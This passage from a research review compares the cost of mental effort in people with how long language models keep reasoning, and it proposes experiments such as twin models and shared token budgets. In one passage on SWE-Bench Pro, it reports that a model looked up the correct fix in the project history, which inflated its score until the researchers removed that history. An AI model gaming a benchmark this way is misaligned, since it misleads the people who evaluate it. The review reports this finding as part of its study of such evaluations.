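The human records also count each change a person made to the grid. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up or answered early while others worked hard and still failed. Adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the human gap between successes and failures. Some of this may come from the task itself, since a person has to fill in the grid to solve a puzzle but can fail without doing so. The gap was also larger on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest.

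The models' failed traces also contained more words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

Wang repeated the analysis on INTUIT, a set of short stories that call for everyday physical and social judgement, and on Cortes, a relational reasoning task. A positive number in this table means that successful attempts were longer:

| Task | People, fitted separately | Models, fitted separately | Interaction, fitted together |
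| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On INTUIT the directions are the same as on the visual puzzles, though the human difference is small enough to be chance.

### How far to trust the difference

Cortes has the largest but least trustworthy interaction. When people and models are fitted separately, successful attempts are longer than failed ones in both groups. The models' sign reverses only in the joint analysis, where both groups share one baseline per problem. People supply almost all the data in that analysis, so the baselines mostly reflect what people find hard. If a problem is unusually hard for models, their long, failed attempts exceed its baseline, and the analysis attributes the extra length to failure. Each model also made only five to eight errors on Cortes. The H-ARC result is more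 reliable because the two groups have opposite signs even when fitted separately.

A bigger limitation, which affects all three tasks, is that the data include only one attempt per model at each problem. The models' slope therefore compares models with one another, not a model's failures with its own successes. Suppose that R1 solves a puzzle in 6,000 tokens and Qwen's QwQ-32B fails it after 15,000. QwQ may have persisted too long, or the puzzle may have been harder for QwQ, in which case using more tokens would be a normal response to difficulty. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated runs of the same model on the same puzzle.

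The human data have a similar gap, since they don't identify the participants. If careful people take longer and succeed more often, successful attempts will take longer on average even if nobody gives up early.

The models also failed most of the visual puzzles (80 to 95% in the four with enough data), so the successful group is small. All six models date from 2025, and Wang didn't test any of the leading closed models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also wrote more on the Cortes problems it got wrong. *How AI agents search* (2026) found that search agents' correct answers usually came with shorter and less repetitive traces, but the differences were generally small and some agents didn't show them.

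### Why a model might keep going

Suppose that the difference is real. For Wang, as in the earlier token-price example, it makes sense to continue while one more step is worth more than it costs, which means while this quantity is positive:

mVOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

mVOC stands for the marginal value of computation. sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, and V(sₜ) is what it can expect if it stops there and gives its best answer. E[…] is the expected improvement from one more step, and κ (kappa) is the cost of that step.

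Suppose a person and a model are both stuck on a puzzle worth 100 points, and the person stops while the model continues. One possible explanation is that their estimates of the gain from another step differ. The step subtracts 3 points for each of them, but the person's estimate of the gain is 1 point and the model's is 5. If further steps rarely add that much, the model's estimate is too high.

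On the other reading, they have the same expectations but a different rule for stopping. Both expect to gain 1 point from another step, but the step costs the person 3 points and the model nothing. Training might also have rewarded features of long responses for their own sake, so that the model's V includes more than correctness. The behaviour would be the same in each case, so attempt lengths alone can't distinguish them.

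A model could produce long failures without weighing anything. A solver might simply work until it finds an answer that passes its own checks or runs out of room. If the checks are reliable, every failure lasts until the limit and every success is shorter. In people, failures are the shorter ones, which requires a different explanation. If the chance of solving the puzzle in the next minute and the chance of stopping without a solution both stay constant, successes and failures last equally long on average. For failures to be shorter, unsuccessful stops have to be concentrated earlier than solutions. People might stop early because they judge that the puzzle isn't worth the trouble, or because they accept a wrong answer that looks right.

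R1 was trained without a length penalty, yet its interaction (−0.58) was the smallest of the four models with enough data. This is a weak reason not to assume that a missing penalty explains the long failures. It doesn't rule out a role for cost, because the confidence intervals overlap and the length penalties for some of the other models are unknown.

Wang proposes an experiment that would help: assign token budgets at random, run the same model many times on the same problem, and ask for an answer when the budget runs out. The quantity to measure is

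p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

which is the chance of a correct answer when the experimenter sets the budget B to b. The "do" matters because it takes the choice of length away from the model. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, continuing is a sensible policy for a model that wants correct answers, even though many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra tokens are buying little. That would still leave two possibilities, that the model expects progress that doesn't come or that it has no reason to stop. To separate them, an experimenter would also have to measure the model's estimate of its chance of success, or change what a token costs it.

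## Testing for a cost built into thinking itself

On the intrinsic-cost account, people may give up early on a hard puzzle because thinking itself is costly. Supporters of this account disagree about where the cost comes from. Hard thinking might use up a limited resource, such as glucose, or leave a by-product that the brain has to clear away. Alternatively, tasks that share the same neural machinery might interfere with each other, limiting how much demanding work the brain can do at once. According to Hack and colleagues, in accounts that start from limits like these, the feeling of effort signals the cost of using scarce processing capacity.

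All these versions predict that people will avoid demanding work even when time, errors and reward are equal. If the cost comes from a depleted resource or a by-product, hard work should also affect the next task, because the brain needs time to recover. Interference doesn't have to affect the next task, since it can end when the current one does.

### Choosing the easier deck

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, used a "demand selection task" to test whether people avoid mental demand. In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured digit. If it was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so the second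 deck made people switch rules far more often. Nobody told them about the difference, but they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials.

The experiment also tested other explanations for this preference. Participants believed they would work for a fixed hour, so they had no reason to think the easier deck would let them leave sooner. Fourteen of them made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve chose the easier deck 71% of the time but said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, so they can't have been trying to please the experimenters.

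Harder trials also take longer, so people may have avoided them just to finish sooner. Kool and colleagues tested this with a game that players could win by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. The keys for adding and removing pieces depended on a colour that kept changing, and switching goals meant reversing the rule for which key to press. Sometimes the number of pieces suddenly jumped, so that a player who had been filling the board might find it nearly empty and quicker to clear. Players accepted a delay to avoid switching: they stayed with the slower goal after 43% of these jumps, but chose the slower goal at the start of a game only 34% of the time.

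The group preference for easier work is well established. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the low-demand option 65% of the time. Individual scores are less reliable. When Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023) tested people twice, four to eight weeks apart, in *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, the two scores correlated at only 0.54. The preference may also depend on how much the options differ in demand. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were close to indifferent when the two levels of demand were similar.

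This unreliability is a problem for *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2013), which depends on individual differences. Fifty students did the demand selection task, answered a questionnaire about self-control and chose between money now and more money later. Those who avoided demand more reported less self-control (r = −0.38) and chose the later payment less often (r = −0.49). Kool and colleagues argue that these correlations favour an intrinsic cost. If self-control were costly only because it means giving up a temptation, it shouldn't be related to demand avoidance in a number task with no temptation. But impatience could explain both results. The task had a fixed number of trials, and trials without a switch are faster, so a student in a hurry might prefer the easier option as well as the immediate money.

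### Which operations cost the most

An intrinsic cost should belong to particular mental operations. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) tried to find out which ones by asking 100 people online to name a fair wage, from 1 to 5 points, for each round of a memory or attention task. The computer then made a random offer. If the offer was higher than the wage, the person did the task and received the offer. If it was lower, they did an easier task for 1 point. People therefore do best by naming the wage they actually want, because asking for too much can lose them work they would have accepted, and asking for too little can leave them doing the work for less than it is worth to them.

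In the 1-back and 2-back tasks, people watched a series of letters and pressed a button when one matched the letter one or two places earlier. In the 3-detect task, they looked for the same letter three times in a row.

| Task | Letters to remember | Accuracy | Average wage requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-back | 1 | 89% | 2.4 |
| 3-detect | 2 | 94% | 2.4 |
| 2-back | 2 | 80% | 2.8 |

People asked for the same wage for 1-back and 3-detect, so remembering a second letter didn't by itself raise the wage. They asked for more to do 2-back, although it requires remembering no more letters than 3-detect. Master and colleagues fitted 84 mathematical models to the wages to see which operations explained them. For most people, the best model had a single cost, for putting new information into memory. Participants gave up an average of 0.87 cents per round to avoid this updating, compared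 with 0.38 cents to avoid interference from misleading letters and 0.26 cents to avoid holding more in memory.

Every round took the same time, so time can't explain the wages. The errors people made had little influence on the wages they asked for, but they may have asked for more on tasks where they expected to make mistakes. The sample may also understate how much people dislike thinking, because only 100 of the 270 people who agreed to take part finished, and those who most disliked the work may have been among those who left.

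### Carry-over and the trouble with ego depletion

The best-known resource theory is ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. If that is true, resisting an impulse in one task should make people worse at a different self-control task right afterwards. According to *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task*, about 80 studies seemed to support this.

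Replications have mostly failed to find the effect. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* covers a dispute over a 2016 replication across many laboratories. Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who defended the theory, objected that other researchers had rarely used the replication's depleting task, and planned a test of their own. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports that test, which had 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30, the size the researchers had specified in advance. In exploratory analyses, the evidence was less clear and the effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue.

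This is strong evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control drain a general supply. It provides little evidence about whether thinking is costly while it happens or what a full day of it does. In the wage study, which took an average of 37 minutes, the estimated costs stayed the same throughout for 98 of the 100 participants.

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, tested whether 6.25 hours of mental work affected people's economic choices. One group of 24 people did hard memory and rule-switching tasks, while 16 others did easy versions for the same time. Between blocks of work, both groups chose between €50 and a smaller reward. The €50 involved a delay, half an hour of further mental work, half an hour of cycling or a risk of receiving nothing, while the smaller reward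 involved little or no delay, effort or risk. The researchers set the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

As the day went on, the hard-task group increasingly chose options that involved less waiting, mental work or cycling, and the easy-task group didn't. Choices about risk showed no such shift. Both groups worked for the same time, so time alone can't explain the difference. The hard tasks affected people's willingness to wait or make an effort rather than their ability to do the tasks, since accuracy didn't fall more in the hard-task group. Both groups reported similar increases in fatigue.

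The biological explanation is weaker. By the end of the day, the hard-task group had more glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals, in a region involved in cognitive control. Wiehler and colleagues propose that the brain makes control more costly to limit the build-up of glutamate. But the difference arose because glutamate fell in the other group, not because it rose in the hard-task group. A separate measure, of how freely glutamate and the related chemical glutamine move, did rise in the hard-task group and correlated with the shift in choices (r = 0.43). Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that glutamate causes the shift.

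*Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) checked whether a harmful build-up of glutamate outside the cells could explain the scans. Glutamate levels differed between the groups by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole per litre. The space between cells is about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre, around a hundred times the level that kills brain cells within minutes. Möller concludes that the scans can't detect realistic changes outside the cells, and that the brain may instead be running low on some metabolic resource. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* examines another possible mechanism, involving ions in the fluid around the cells. The finding that people's choices changed doesn't depend on any of these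 mechanisms being right, but another group should repeat the experiment with more than 40 people.

### What would count as an intrinsic cost in a model

A language model's weights don't normally change while it is in use, so a hard session has no effect on the next one unless software passes on text or notes. A model therefore doesn't carry fatigue between sessions the way a person may carry it from the morning into the afternoon.

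Longer reasoning uses more electricity, but like the price on a user's bill, this affects the model's choices only if it is included in the prompt or the training. Energy is a poor explanation for mental effort costs in people too, since Wiehler and colleagues point out that the brain's total energy use hardly varies with what a person is thinking about. Their theory instead requires a local chemical change that the brain can detect and respond to. The equivalent in a model would be some trace of recent work that affects how much more work the model does.

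Earlier text in a session can affect how a model handles later tasks. Models often perform worse when the context is very long, but this is a limit on ability and not necessarily a cost. To test for a cost, an experimenter could fill the context with either hard or easy problems of the same total length, then offer the model a choice between an easy task and a hard one. If the model chose the easy task more often after the hard problems, even though it could still do both equally well, that could be evidence of a cost. But models learn from human writing, in which people complain and slow down after hard work, so the model might just be continuing that pattern.

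Researchers could also give models a version of the demand selection task. The model would choose between two options with neutral names, one of which changes the rule more often. It would then see a digit and a rule, and answer in one word with its reasoning switched off, so both options would use about the same number of tokens. The questions should be easy enough for the model to answer correctly almost every time. The names and their order should change between runs, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. In a standard model, one more token takes about the same amount of computation whether or not the rule has just changed, so a switching cost has no obvious source. Consistent avoidance of the option with more switches would therefore be surprising, and researchers would again need to rule out imitation of people first.

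Effort discounting would measure the size of a cost. Mækelæ and colleagues had people choose between a harder memory task for $2 and an easy one for less. The easy offer started at $1 and moved up or down by shrinking amounts over six choices, until the person was roughly indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between $1.40 for the easy task and $2 for the harder one values avoiding the extra difficulty at $0.60. These prices were more stable than demand selection scores, with a correlation of about 0.80 between sessions. But the two measures were unrelated, so a model that passed one test might fail the other, as people do. Paying a model is also harder than paying a person, because a promise of money in a prompt works as a reward only if training has made it do so.

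### Evolution as an outside trainer

One objection to contrasting human effort costs with the token costs that trainers impose is that evolution imposed the human costs from outside too. If our ancestors did better when they saved hard thinking for important problems, natural selection could have favoured people who found hard thinking unpleasant. Similarly, a length penalty can give a model a preference for short answers that stays in the weights after the penalty ends.

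The objection is right that the external origin of λ is not enough to show that a model has no effort cost. A preference from training can still be the model's own, just as an inherited dislike of hard thinking is still the person's own.

The two costs still apply to different things. A length penalty applies to tokens, so it could lead a model to prefer a short, difficult problem to a long, easy one. In the study by Master and colleagues, wages depended on the mental operations, even though every round took the same time. The human cost also seems to change with the work a person has recently done, as it did in the study by Wiehler and colleagues, while a trained preference stays fixed in the weights, though context can change how the model applies it. A fixed cost per token would still be a cost, so the main question is whether training has left the model with a cost at all or only with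 a habit of writing short answers.

### A habit of stopping or a cost the model weighs

A model may write short answers out of a habit of stopping early, because training made such answers more likely. It may instead represent a cost, meaning an internal quantity that increases with the expected amount of work and counts against the reward when the model makes a choice. Both can produce the same record of answer lengths.

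Some theories of human effort make this distinction harder to draw. Parr, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive effort and active inference*, define effort as the distance between what a person would do from habit and what they are inclined to do once they take their goals into account:

effort = Σ P_G(π) × ln(P_G(π) / P_E(π))

Here π is a possible course of action, P_E(π) is its probability from habit alone, and P_G(π) is its probability after considering the goal and the situation. Σ sums over all possible actions. In the Stroop task, suppose habit gives a 90% chance of reading the word and a 10% chance of naming the colour. If the goal reverses these chances, the effort is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the goal only raises the chance of naming the colour to 20%, the effort is about 0.04, and the person will usually give the wrong answer.

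The same formula would give 1.76 for a model that normally writes a short answer 90% of the time but writes a long one 90% of the time when asked to. This value measures how far the model's behavior moved from its default, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model penalized the change.

Kool and colleagues faced a similar problem with their board game. Players might have stayed with the slower goal because they were used to pressing certain keys, rather than to avoid the effort of switching. So the researchers paid another 51 people 1 or 10 cents per completed game. These players stayed with the slower goal after a jump 32% of the time, close to the 30% who chose it at the start. Since payment reduced the avoidance of switching, habit probably wasn't the whole explanation. But players who earned 10 cents behaved no differently from those who earned 1 cent, and a reward can also help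 people overcome a habit. A price that rises with the amount of work would be better evidence.

An experiment on twin models could look for such a price:

1. Train a model to choose whichever of two tasks is worth more points, using pairs that need the same number of tokens. This makes points matter to its choices without teaching it how to trade them against length.
2. Make two copies and train both on the same problems, with 1 point for each correct answer. For one copy, also subtract 0.0001 points per token. Include some of the equal-length choices so that points continue to matter to both.
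3. Remove the penalty. Offer each twin a short task worth 1 point or a longer one worth more, and state roughly how many tokens each needs. Adjust the larger reward until the twin chooses each task half the time.

Both twins must be able to solve the tasks almost every time with the same number of tokens. Otherwise the penalized twin might avoid long tasks because it has become worse at them. Both twins should inherit any preference that the original model picked up from human writing, so the comparison is between the twins and not between a model and a person.

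If the penalized twin has learned a cost equal to its old penalty, it should require an extra 0.1 points for 1,000 more tokens, 0.2 for 2,000 and 0.4 for 4,000. The other twin should require little or nothing. If the penalized twin has only a habit of writing briefly, it should accept the longer task for about the same extra reward as the other twin, then perhaps write too little to finish it. It might instead reject any task described as long, however large the reward or small the difference in length, which would suggest a learned reaction to the word "long" more than a cost per token.

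A third copy could learn to be brief by imitating the penalized twin's answers. If it wrote equally short answers but chose longer tasks without extra points, the penalty rather than brevity itself would explain why the penalized twin needed extra points to choose them. Researchers could then look inside the penalized twin for activity that tracks the length of the task offered, and check whether weakening that activity makes the twin choose long tasks for fewer points. Kool and colleagues cite some comparable evidence from brain scans of people. The nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards, responded less to rewards paired with more demanding work.

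Even if a model requires the same extra reward for each token, it could be avoiding length rather than hard thinking. To tell which, researchers could measure the reward the penalized twin requires for 2,000 tokens of copying and for 2,000 tokens of difficult proof, with equal chances of success. If it requires the same reward for both, it has learned a cost of writing. If thinking had an intrinsic cost, the twin would require more reward for the proof.

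## Testing for an opportunity cost

Thinking could have an opportunity cost even if no mental operation had a cost of its own, because attention given to one task isn't available for another. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) built a theory of mental effort on this idea, as an alternative to the view that hard thinking uses up a physical resource.

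They argue that some mental processes, especially those that control attention and keep goals in mind, can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. In their account, the mind estimates this opportunity cost and weighs it against the benefits of continuing. People consciously feel the result of that calculation as effort, which pushes them to shift some of these processes to something else, so performance on the original task falls.

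People almost always have an alternative to the task, because they can daydream anywhere. *Feeling the force* explains that harder tasks therefore have a higher opportunity cost, because people can daydream during an easy memory task but not during a hard one.

The theory predicts that a task should feel harder when a better alternative appears, even if the task itself hasn't changed, whereas a purely intrinsic cost would stay the same. For example, doing a tax return should feel harder with a phone on the desk.

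### Tests in people

The theory requires people to keep track of what their time and attention are worth, as Toro-Serey and McGuire (2021) point out. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested this by giving people 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many short trials as they could. The reward for a correct answer drifted between a few cents and almost a dollar. After a run of high rewards, time was expensive, because a slow answer delayed the next reward. To earn the most, a person should keep thinking about a trial only while

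R × P′(t) > ρ

R is the reward for this trial, P′(t) is how fast the chance of a correct answer is rising after t seconds, and ρ (rho) is the average reward per second. Suppose a trial pays 50 cents and another tenth of a second would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points, which is worth 1 cent. The extra time is worth taking if the session pays an average of 8 cents per second, because it then costs 0.8 cents, but not if the session pays 12 cents per second, because it then costs 1.2 cents.

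In all three experiments, participants answered faster and made more errors when the average reward was high. The tasks were comparing numbers of dots, responding to a circle's colour while ignoring its position, and switching between two rules. Otto and Daw interpret the errors as a withdrawal of effort. Speed alone doesn't explain them, because accuracy in the circle task fell even among equally fast responses, and slower responses in the switching task weren't more accurate.

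But under the same formula, people should think longer when the current trial pays more, and the reward had no reliable effect. Participants may have given little attention to the amounts, since the cents on the screen added up to a bonus of only $1 to $3.

Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*, repeated the circle task with 68 people. They again found more errors at high reward rates when the circle's position conflicted with its colour, but no change in speed. However, people's recent accuracy predicted their current accuracy better than their recent earnings did, and the reward amounts added nothing to the prediction. The same pattern appeared in 120 practice trials without rewards. Spronkers and colleagues, who include Otto and Daw, suggest that people monitor their errors, concentrating more when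 doing badly and relaxing when doing well.

Some of this effect could be a statistical artefact. In a limited run of trials, a person's above-average stretches have to balance the below-average ones, so lower accuracy tends to follow high recent accuracy even if effort never changes. Either way, the original result is no longer good evidence that people track opportunity costs.

In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) let students choose, on half the trials, between an easy letter task and a harder one about prime numbers. Students who were much slower on the harder task switched to it less often. The amount of money students would give up to avoid hard work predicted their switching much less well. The link with slowness fits an opportunity cost, since a slower task takes up more time, but the study didn't vary what else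 the students could do with that time. They might equally have avoided the harder task because they disliked how difficult it was.

Opportunity cost does seem to affect simpler behaviour. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* found that it influenced how soon people began an action when nothing prompted them. For mental effort, a better test would keep one task fixed, improve the alternative, and measure how much people would pay to avoid the task. Braver and colleagues (2013) warn in a commentary that some of the theory's predictions may be untestable without such economic measures.

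### Whether effort feels like a forgone alternative

Holton and Holton object that the theory needs two meanings of "cost". In one example, someone reads a difficult book while tempted by the television. The book turns out to be good, and reading stops feeling effortful, although the television is as attractive as before. So effort must depend on how the alternative compares with the current task. In another example, someone is cycling up a steep hill to a party when they hear that Beyoncé has turned up. The party is now worth far more than anything else they could do, but the climb still feels effortful, so this cost seems to be absolute.

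Kurzban and colleagues could answer that their theory is about mental machinery and doesn't have to explain physical fatigue. Holton and Holton want one account of both mental and physical effort, because they doubt that the two are sharply distinct. It isn't obvious that a theory of mental effort has to cover both.

Their other objection is harder to answer. A child who watches television instead of doing homework gives up the benefits of the homework, but watching doesn't feel effortful. A defender could say that television hardly uses the limited machinery, but that reply doesn't work for a couple in a furious argument who know that their time would be better spent on something else. Arguing takes plenty of attention, yet stopping feels like the effort. Bermúdez defends the cost view by treating effort as resistance to an impulse to stop, with the estimated cost setting the strength of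 the impulse. Holton and Holton reply that the resistance explains the feeling and the cost is unnecessary.

If they are right, the opportunity-cost theory is wrong about what effort feels like, but it could still be right about how people divide their attention, which is the part researchers can test in a model.

### Who bears the loss when a model keeps thinking

In a single call, a language model usually has one task. If it stops after 500 tokens instead of 5,000, it can't use the other 4,500 for something else. Separate conversations don't compete for its attention either, because a provider can run many copies at once. A longer response does take up the user's time and the provider's hardware, which could be serving someone else.

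Sun and colleagues estimate the user's share by adding the value of waiting time to the bill:

total cost = bill + w × N / (3,600 × r)

N is the number of tokens generated, r is the number generated per second, and w is an hourly wage, here the US average of $33.54. At 100 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds and cost the user about $0.93 in time. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, including waiting time raised the mean cost at the highest setting tested from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing useful while waiting, so it is probably too high for someone who answers email in the meantime.

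A length penalty can account for some of this loss during training. But the penalty stays fixed, while an opportunity cost changes with the value of the alternatives. To test for an opportunity cost in a model, we need to see whether its token use changes when an alternative becomes more valuable.

### Spending more for no extra success

The first question is whether models adjust their spending to what it can achieve. Sun and colleagues tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The four benchmarks were AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. For each model and benchmark, they changed only the effort setting. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve its success,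 the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 new questions but failed all four attempts at five it had solved before. When GPT-5.6-sol was raised to its highest tested setting on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. These reversals don't show that extra thinking made the models worse, because each Terminal-Bench task ran only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

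Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the correct fix, which the original SWE-Bench Pro files could include in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort. At the highest effort, it solved 77.3% of the problems. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% at both low and highest effort.

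The models were also poor at choosing their own setting from the task description. Their choices did not consistently produce better results than random assignment. This is a problem for any agent that has to divide a token budget among tasks, because it needs some idea of which task will benefit from more tokens, though it could still learn this while working.

A simpler policy started at the lowest setting and retried at the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest setting, this reduced the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected software problems. Unsurprisingly, the policy also solved at least as many tasks, because it kept the low-effort successes and retried the rest. It needs a reliable check, which many users don't have.

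### Multiplier or ceiling

The fixed multiplier that Sun and colleagues describe would lengthen responses even to easy problems, whereas the ceiling that Hu and Wang proposed for gpt-oss would not affect a response that ends before reaching it.

A price per token predicts something else again. This table uses the earlier formula for the best length, with a correct answer worth 1 and the example prices for settings 25 and 100:

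| Problem | Best length at 25 | Best length at 100 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (s = 100) | 391 | 691 | 1.8 times |
| Medium (s = 1,000) | 1,609 | 4,609 | 2.9 times |
| Hard (s = 3,000) | 1,532 | 10,532 | 6.9 times |

The easy problem gets longer, which a ceiling wouldn't explain, but by a smaller factor than the hard one.

Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a simple ceiling, because costs rose so much on tasks that low effort had already solved. The results don't show a fixed multiplier either, because the increase differed between benchmarks. From its lowest reasoning setting to the highest one tested, GPT-5.6-sol's mean cost on tasks it always solved rose 2.5 times on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times on SWE-Bench Pro.

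The two studies probably disagree because they used different models and tasks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort words in the system message, while at least three of the models that Sun and colleagues tested learned their settings from rewards that depended on length. Hu and Wang also used short tasks such as arithmetic, which leave little to do once the model has an answer. A software agent can always run another test or read another file. GPT-5.6-sol's average number of calls on the always-solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Running gpt-oss on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.6 on simple arithmetic would help show whether the models or the tasks matter more.

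### When tokens have another use

A model comes closer to the human situation when several things draw on the same limited supply. Suppose that an agent has B tokens for two problems, X and Y, worth V_X and V_Y. If its chance of success on each follows the earlier curve, the best split makes one more token equally valuable on both:

(V_X / s_X) × exp(−t_X / s_X) = (V_Y / s_Y) × exp(−t_Y / s_Y) = μ

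Here t_X and t_Y are the tokens spent on each problem, and they add up to B. The opportunity cost of a token, μ (mu), is what a token spent on X would have been worth on Y. No one has to set μ. It rises when Y becomes more valuable or the budget shrinks, and it is zero if there are more tokens than the two problems can use.

The same trade-off can occur between the steps of one task. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs, each attempt had a $5 limit, and a correct solution that cost more counted as a failure. Money spent on early checks therefore couldn't be spent on later repairs. But an agent has a reason to economize under such a limit only if it knows about it or has trained under one.

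A context window limits how much text a model can handle at once, so a long digression early in a task may leave no room for a file that the agent needs later. This matters little while the window is mostly empty, and the lost space can be recovered if the software deletes old reasoning. Text that stays also adds to the bill at every later step, because the model rereads it. If each step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total rereading. GPT-5.6-sol's input charges followed much the same pattern, rising from $0.17 to $0.60 as its calls on the always-solved software tasks nearly doubled.

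Under a deadline, the limited resource is time. Tokens are a poor measure of it, since the same response takes longer on a slower server. Terminal-Bench stops agents when a time limit runs out, and Sun and colleagues extended the limits by three to nine times for the open-weight models. To decide whether another check is worthwhile, an agent needs the time remaining and a rough estimate of how long its next step will take.

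Several agents can also share one allowance. Each agent's tokens then reduce what the others can do, but an agent rewarded only for its own part has no incentive to use fewer. A coordinator could deduct μ from each agent's reward for every token it uses, which would lead the agents to the best split without their knowing about one another's problems. The LACONIC training method similarly adjusts a penalty until the average length reaches a target. An agent that responds to such a penalty still needn't represent the alternative uses of its tokens, because the coordinator has already taken them into account.

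### Changing the value of a second task

A reader can test for an opportunity cost by keeping problem X fixed and changing the value of problem Y. The model should see both problems and their values at the start, then solve X in one call and Y in the next, which makes it clear how many tokens went to each. The two calls share 4,000 tokens, so whatever the model doesn't use on X is available for Y. The software should show the model how many tokens remain.

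Suppose that X is worth 1 point and s is 1,000 for both problems. A model that divides the budget in the best way would do this:

| Value of Y | Tokens on X | Chance of solving X | Opportunity cost per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | 86% | 0.00014 |
| 2 | 1,653 | 81% | 0.00019 |
| 4 | 1,307 | 73% | 0.00027 |
| 10 | 849 | 57% | 0.00043 |

Real problems won't follow the curve exactly, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. The researcher should first cut the model off at various lengths to confirm that more tokens improve its accuracy on both problems. Points also have to influence the model's behavior, which may require training like that of the twins in the previous section. That training shouldn't include shared budgets, or the model might learn the answer as a rule.

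In the most important control, each problem has its own 2,000 tokens, so changing Y's value should not affect how much the model writes on X. If the model still writes less on X when Y is worth 10 points, it is reacting to the mention of a valuable task rather than to the loss of tokens. If it writes the same amount on X in every condition, it may have a fixed habit, or it may not have understood that the tokens were shared.

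Another control makes Y valuable but quick. If s is 100 for Y, raising Y's value from 1 to 10 should take about 210 tokens from X, compared with about 1,150 in the table. A model that cuts X just as sharply when Y is quick is responding to Y's value rather than to the opportunity cost, which depends on how much the extra tokens would help.

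## Testing whether effort follows what the agent wants

People may hold back on a task even when thinking is easy and they have nothing better to do, because they don't care about the result or doubt that trying will change it. The motivational account explains effort mainly by how much a person values the outcome and how much they believe effort improves their chances, which psychologists call efficacy. The expected value of control formula includes both, as the value of each outcome and how its probability changes with control. Each should matter more when the other is high, because a large reward is no reason to try if trying doesn't change the chance of getting it.

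The account also explains why people give up on very hard tasks. Frömer and colleagues point out that as a task gets harder, people concentrate more at first but start to disengage once further effort stops helping.

Fatigue can also be a change in priorities without any loss of ability. After a day of bookkeeping, someone may still be able to do another page but would rather go home. The daylong experiment by Wiehler and colleagues fits this reading, since the hard-task group became less willing to work or wait for money, while its accuracy relative to the other group did not change. But a rising cost of control would lead to the same choices.

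### Reward and efficacy in people

Reward and efficacy are hard to separate in ordinary life, because work that can't succeed also pays less on average. Frömer and colleagues separated them with a cue before each Stroop trial. The cue showed the size of the reward and whether getting it would depend on the participant's speed and accuracy (high efficacy) or on a weighted coin flip (low efficacy). The researchers kept adjusting the coin's odds so that participants could expect to earn the same amount under both rules.

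In the first experiment, with 21 people, the larger reward sped up correct answers by about 10 milliseconds, and high efficacy sped them up by about 15. In the second, with 44 people, the speedups were about 5 and 6 milliseconds, and the reward's effect was about 9 milliseconds larger when efficacy was high. The first experiment showed a difference of similar size, but with so few people it could have been chance. A third experiment, with 35 people, used four levels of reward and four of efficacy, and found all three effects again. Accuracy didn't fall, so people weren't simply rushing.

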